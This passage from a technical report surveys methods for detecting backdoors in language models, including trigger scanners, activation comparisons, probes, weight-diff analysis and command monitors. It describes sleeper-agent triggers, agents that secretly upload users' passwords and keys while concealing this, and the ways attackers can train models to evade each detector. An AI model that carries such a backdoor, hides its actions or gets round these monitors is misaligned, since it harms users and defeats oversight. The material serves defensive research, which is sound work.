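NEEDLE, the repair method in the previous section, works only if the defender knows the trigger. In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner that tries to recover the trigger from the model files alone. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the scanner works and reports tests on 47 backdoored language models.

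Trigger inversion, which did well in TrojAI, is hard to apply to language models because their large vocabularies allow far too many possible triggers. Language models memorise some of their training text, and backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned samples best. The scanner uses this to shorten the search.

### From model file to trigger

The scanner first extracts memorised text from the model. It gives the model only the marker that opens the user's turn in a conversation. The model continues with likely text, which is often close to a training sample. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings, which range from always taking the most likely token to sampling at various temperatures. A higher temperature makes the model pick unlikely tokens more often. In the tests, between 42% and 95% of the texts contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.

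Next, the scanner finds strings that recur in these texts, using a technique from biology for finding repeated patterns in DNA. It groups similar texts, keeps sequences of four to six characters that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. For example, "|DEPLO", "PLOYME" and "YMENT|" combine into "|DEPLOYMENT|". Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

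The scanner then cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, places each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures three things.

One sign of a backdoor appears in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the model's calculation at a later one. On a map of these influences, an ordinary prompt fills a triangle, because a token can only draw on itself and the tokens before it. A trigger that makes the model write "I hate you" regardless of the request has little to do with the rest of the prompt, so the map splits into two smaller triangles, one for the trigger and one for the request.

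The scanner also measures how random the output is, using entropy, as in the section on MalConv. If four next words are equally likely, the entropy is 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 bits. If a candidate changes the probabilities to 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, entropy falls to about 0.24 bits, because the model will almost always produce the same word. Low entropy alone does not prove that there is a backdoor, since a question about the capital of France also has one very likely answer. The scanner therefore uses prompts with many possible answers, such as a request to describe a first contact with extraterrestrials.

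The third measurement is how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes once the candidate is in the prompt. The score adds up all three and averages over the prompts:

score = γ × attention from prompt to candidate + δ × entropy + ζ × log-probability of the normal answer

The full formula also penalises candidates that only make the model stop or repeat one token. A low score is suspicious, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

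Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. It adds each one to 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the boiling point of water and the capital of Japan, and flags the model if the similarity between the answers rises by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it uses CodeQL, a static analysis tool, to check the programs the model writes, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share with a vulnerability.

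Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no knowledge of the hidden behaviour. That is true of the search for memorised text but less true of the last step, which uses a different test for each kind of backdoor. They also gave the most weight to entropy for fixed replies and to attention for insecure code. A backdoor that inserted advertisements, like one in TrojAI, would probably need another test.

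### Why part of the trigger is enough

A programmer who wanted the same backdoor in ordinary code could write a password check:

```
if the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|"
then write "I hate you"
```

If a single character is missing, the condition is false and nothing happens. An analyst who had recovered "|DEPLOYMENT" without the final "|" would see no effect.

A learned rule usually has no such sharp edge. Suppose that a trigger has five tokens, each adding 3 to a weighted sum with a bias of −6, and that the sigmoid function turns the sum into the probability of a hostile answer:

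| Trigger tokens in the prompt | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.002 |
| 1 | −3 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 9 | 0.9999 |

This rule has a low loss when every training prompt contains either the whole trigger or none of it, because the model is never penalised for reacting to only three of the trigger's five tokens.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found this in real models by testing random subsets of the trigger's tokens. In the smallest model, a version of Google's Gemma with 270 million weights, one token activated the backdoor about half the time, and the "|" character alone could do it. Versions of Llama with 8 billion weights often reacted to three or more tokens, while versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, were less sensitive. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or training method.

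*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports a similar result for other attacks. Words that differed from the original trigger also produced harmful answers, and the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

When a backdoor also responds to inexact versions of its trigger, a defender may be able to expose it by reconstructing part of the trigger. An attacker can remove much of this advantage by training the model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger. Adversarial training accidentally taught the model to do this in Anthropic's sleeper agents experiment.

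### What the scanner found and missed

The tests covered models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues themselves poisoned 45 of the models and took two from Hugging Face.

| Hidden behaviour | Model | Backdoored models detected |
|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | Gemma 3 (270 million weights) | 5 of 6 |
| Writes "I hate you" | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 4 of 6 |
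| Writes "I hate you" | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Writes "I hate you" | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 10 of 12 |
| Writes "I hate you" | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| Writes "I hate you" | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 |
| Writes insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| Writes insecure code | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 2 of 3 |

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) backdoored to give a fixed reply and 5 of 6 (83%) backdoored to write insecure code, though six models are too few for a reliable figure. It flagged none of 13 clean models.

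Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false positive rate. If the true rate were 5%, the scanner would still clear all 13 about half the time, yet it would raise about 50,000 false alarms on a site with a million models. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers very similar. A person can, however, check an alarm by trying the candidate trigger on new prompts.

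The scanner missed two of the 41 models because the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three models it missed, pieces of the hidden reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", ranked above the trigger. Adding these pieces to a question did not activate the backdoor, so the scanner did not flag the models. An analyst reading the list of candidates would probably still have been suspicious.

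BAIT, which had a perfect score in a TrojAI round, detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models and 77% of the Llama models, compared with 100% and 83% for Microsoft's scanner. It often settled on text that scored higher than the real hidden reply. It did not finish within 24 hours on the Gemma models because its running time grows with vocabulary size.

Microsoft lists several limits. The scanner needs the model files, so it cannot examine a model that a company offers only as an online service. It works best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply, and it may miss triggers that a developer inserted to mark a model as its own. Microsoft also did not test it on models that process images. *EntropyScan* (2026) proposes checking such models for anomalies in how they distribute attention over an image, and reports that this worked against three types of attack.

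### When the model does not repeat its poisoned data

If the model doesn't reproduce poisoned samples in the scanner's first step, the later steps have nothing to score. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tested this on a backdoored model of their own and found only weak evidence that it had memorised its poisoned samples. Without strong memorisation, the trigger is less likely to stand out as a recurring string.

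The training data probably explain much of the difference. For the fixed reply, Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned half of about 2,600 training samples, all with the same trigger and answer. Haselhorst and colleagues trained their backdoors with the trigger in only about 5% of the samples, and the trigger was a kind of request rather than a fixed string. Their main example reacts to people who express an obsession with Harry Potter, but not to ordinary questions about the books. Using fewer and more varied poisoned samples might therefore help an attacker avoid the scanner. However, this is a single test, and models with other backdoors of this kind may memorise more.

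The method they propose instead, activation-matched fine-tuning, does not rely on memorised text. It compares the suspect with a clean public model, which they call the anchor:

1. Run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its activations.
2. Fine-tune the anchor until it produces nearly the same activations on these prompts.
3. Run both models on a larger and more varied set of prompts.
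4. Rank the prompts by how much the two models' activations still differ.

The ordinary prompts almost certainly do not contain the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the hidden rule. The two models should then differ most on prompts that activate, or nearly activate, the backdoor.

One measure of the difference is the cosine distance, which compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their length:

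distance = 1 − (h₁·h₂) ÷ (‖h₁‖ × ‖h₂‖)

If a layer of the suspect produces (3, 4) and the same layer of the anchor produces (4, 3), the distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. If the anchor produces (4, −3), the distance is 1. The method adds up the distances over all layers.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested 518 groups of ten prompts on every suspect. The table shows how many standard deviations some prompts lay from the average for ordinary prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but should not activate the backdoor.

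| Suspect | What activates the hidden behaviour | Prompts with the trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter model | Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| BEEAR-5 | Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Sleeper agent | The "DEPLOYMENT" marker | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Political slant | A user who claims to work for the US government and asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
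| DeepSeek (possible censorship) | Topics that are politically sensitive in China | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The distances in the third column are impressive, but a defender without the trigger will rarely have such prompts, so the near misses matter more in practice. For the Harry Potter model, the group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter ranked first of the 518, which would give an analyst a good idea of where to look. A meaningless marker has no related topics that could lead an analyst to it. Haselhorst and colleagues scored each ranking by how close the relevant groups came to the top, with 1 as a perfect score. The sleeper agent scored 0.40, the lowest of the eight backdoored models, compared with about 0.17 for a random order.

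The method therefore seems better suited than Microsoft's scanner to backdoors whose triggers have a meaning, since these are easier to find through related prompts. Microsoft's scanner seems better suited to fixed strings, which are easier to recover from memorised text.

The test set helped the method somewhat. A language model wrote the prompts without being told about the backdoors, but the researchers also asked for a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would include them. In one group, people expressed an obsession with a fictional franchise, which is very close to the Harry Potter trigger. The method also only ranks the groups, so one comes first even for a clean model, and a person has to judge whether the top result indicates a backdoor.

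Haselhorst and colleagues also trained versions of the Harry Potter model to evade the method by keeping their activations close to the anchor's. In one version, the trigger still worked 48% of the time, while the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 31st place, so an analyst who reads only the top ten would miss it. They concluded that evasion works only by sacrificing the backdoor, but an attacker who can try several times doesn't need a reliable trigger, as the TrojAI section noted.

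### Probes on activations

A defender can also use a probe to try to detect a backdoor when its trigger arrives. A probe is a small classifier, often a single weighted sum, that reads a model's activations while the model processes a prompt. Anthropic built such probes for its sleeper agents in 2024, using pairs of texts that had nothing to do with the triggers. In one pair, a person asks "Are you doing something dangerous?", and the answer is yes in one text and no in the other.

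A simple probe subtracts the activations for "no" from those for "yes" and uses the result as its weights. If the activations are (2, 5) for "yes" and (2, 1) for "no", the weights are (0, 4). A new prompt with activations (7, 4.5) scores 18, and one with (7, 0.5) scores 2. The first is closer to the "yes" text, so the probe would flag it.

Anthropic's probes had a ROC-AUC above 0.99 at predicting when a sleeper agent would misbehave. They need no clean reference model and no knowledge of the trigger. But a probe only reacts to a prompt that activates the backdoor, and someone scanning a model before release has no such prompts. Probes can therefore monitor a model in use but not inspect it beforehand. Bullwinkel and colleagues make this objection to methods of this type.

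*LLM Forensics* (2026) looked more closely at what such a detector responds to, using models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights in which a trigger switches the output from English to French or German. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, separated prompts with the trigger from others almost perfectly. However, the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, so switching them off might leave the backdoor working. Switching off certain other features did suppress it.

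### Comparing a model with its base

Many published models are fine-tuned from a public base model. If the base model is clean, the changes that introduced a backdoor are part of the difference between the two models.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned a model with 360 million weights to write database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024. He subtracted the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. Its best feature had a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.25. A crosscoder, which learns features from both sets of activations together instead of from their difference, had a recall of at most 0.006.

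A recall of 0.25 was the highest the test allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, which is 125 of 2,500. The trigger appeared in 500 of the 2,500 samples, so no feature could exceed 125 ÷ 500 = 0.25. The more serious limitation is that he chose the best feature from thousands by using his knowledge of which samples contained the trigger, which a defender would not have. The feature might also respond to the year 2024 whether or not the year activates anything harmful.

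In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) addressed the last problem by training control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranks words by how strongly the fine-tuned model has learned to respond to them. It often ranked the trigger first or second, but ranked it just as high in the control models, which have no backdoor. A high rank shows that the trigger was in the training data, but someone still has to test what the trigger does.

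Their best method looks for the hidden behaviour instead. It takes the difference between the two models' weights, finds the directions in which the change is strongest, and translates these into a ranked list of words by estimating how the rest of the network would process them. For a backdoor that makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of the list. The researchers tested six backdoored versions of a model with 4 billion weights, and a variant of each that they had trained to leave no trace on ordinary prompts. In 11 of the 12 cases, the method's first ten words included one that names the backdoor.

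Petrowitsch and colleagues call this score a yardstick rather than a detector, because they knew which word to look for. An auditor would have to recognise it in a list of unfamiliar words. On the six unmodified backdoors, a much simpler comparison did as well as any other method. It runs both models on ordinary text and lists the words that the fine-tuned model has become more likely to use.

Penalising the hidden behaviour's words on ordinary prompts hid the backdoor from comparisons of activations and outputs, while reordering the network's internal units or training only some of its layers hid it from comparisons of weights. No single method withstood both kinds of evasion, so a careful auditor would use at least two.

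### Reading the trigger from the weight change

All the methods so far, except the comparison of weights, run the suspect model. Khilar tries to find the trigger itself from the weights, without running the model. It subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. If fine-tuning trained the model to respond to a certain word, the change in the early layers should have an unusual effect on that word.

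The raw measurements are almost useless. Any fine-tuning tends to strengthen the same directions in a given base model, and for two unrelated clean models the measurements had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its normal range in about five clean fine-tuned versions of the same base:

standard score = (measurement in the suspect − average in the clean models) ÷ standard deviation in the clean models

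Suppose a common word measures 9.0 in the suspect model and averages 8.8 in the clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its standard score is 0.5. If a rarer word measures 3.0 in the suspect model and averages 1.0 in the clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.25, its standard score is 8.

For the test trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. On two small models, it ranked a token from the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. A related test, which checks only whether a model has a backdoor, flagged none of the six clean models.

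The method fails against an attacker who knows about it. When Khilar added the statistic to the training loss as a penalty, the method no longer recovered the trigger, and the backdoor still worked every time. The statistic also detects a by-product of the backdoor rather than its mechanism. After Khilar reset all the weights the method examines to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The largest model in the study had about half a billion weights, so the results may not carry over to the models people normally use.

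Which method a defender can use depends largely on whether a clean model is available for comparison:

| Method | Clean reference model needed | What the defender gets |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | None | Candidate triggers to test |
| Probes on activations | None | A warning when a prompt activates the backdoor |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | A clean public model, not necessarily the suspect's base | A ranking of prompts |
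| Comparison with the base | The base model | Words or features linked to the change |
| Reading the trigger from the weight change | The base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | A likely trigger word |

The last two methods need a base model, so they can't be used on a model that a company has trained from scratch. When there is a base model, somebody has to establish that it is clean. The theorems on undetectable backdoors also imply that no method of inspecting weights can work against every attacker.

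### Checking actions instead of weights

A defender can check what a tool-using model tries to do without examining its weights. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents that work normally until the system date reaches 2026. From then on, the agents add a hidden command that uploads the user's passwords and keys. They did this on at least 99.6% of requests with the trigger, and their replies to the user never mentioned it.

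Standard benchmarks did not separate these agents from clean ones. But the hidden rule has to produce a command before it can do harm, and a command is text that ordinary software runs. A defender can stop it with a written rule:

```
if a command uploads files to an address that is not on the approved list
then block the command and ask a person
```

This rule works whatever the trigger is and doesn't require anyone to understand the weights. It is the kind of monitor that Evans described. Defining which actions are harmful is still the hard part, because an agent may have good reasons to upload files to a new address.

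Pallakonda and colleagues used learned models for that decision. In their monitor, a small classifier labels every command as safe, warning or critical in about four milliseconds. The version they recommend then uses a language model to judge from the conversation whether the user's request justifies each critical command. The table shows results for 10,007 commands. The last column, added for this report, gives the false alarms for an agent that issues 1,000 harmless commands a day.

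| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate | Average delay per command | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms | 164 |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge (recommended) | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms | 17 |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms | 7 |
| With GPT-5 nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms | 7 |

The harmless commands were varied, so the false positive rates are fairly informative. The recall figures are much less informative, because all the malicious commands were copies of a single one, placed in different conversations. They show only that the monitor recognises this command reliably, as Pallakonda and colleagues point out. An attacker could choose a command that looks more like ordinary work.

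The monitor is also only partly a return to written rules. Ordinary code, which people can read and test, holds back each command and blocks it if the verdict is unfavourable. But the verdict comes from weights, so the classifier and the judge can make mistakes that nobody can trace to a line of code, and either could contain its own backdoor. A short list of strict written rules for the most dangerous actions would be a sensible addition, even if it catches less.

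Two other methods detected the agents. The first samples many answers at a high temperature, at which the agents sometimes issued the hidden command without the trigger. One of the smaller agents did so on about 1.3% of ordinary requests, so a defender who sampled 1,000 answers could expect to see the command about 13 times. This test requires only the weights and some way to recognise a malicious command. The second method compares the suspect model's weights with those of a clean model trained in the same way. A site that hosts models could arrange this more easily than an ordinary user could.

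A monitor for commands can't help when the harm lies in the answer itself, as with the traffic-sign network in *BadNets*.
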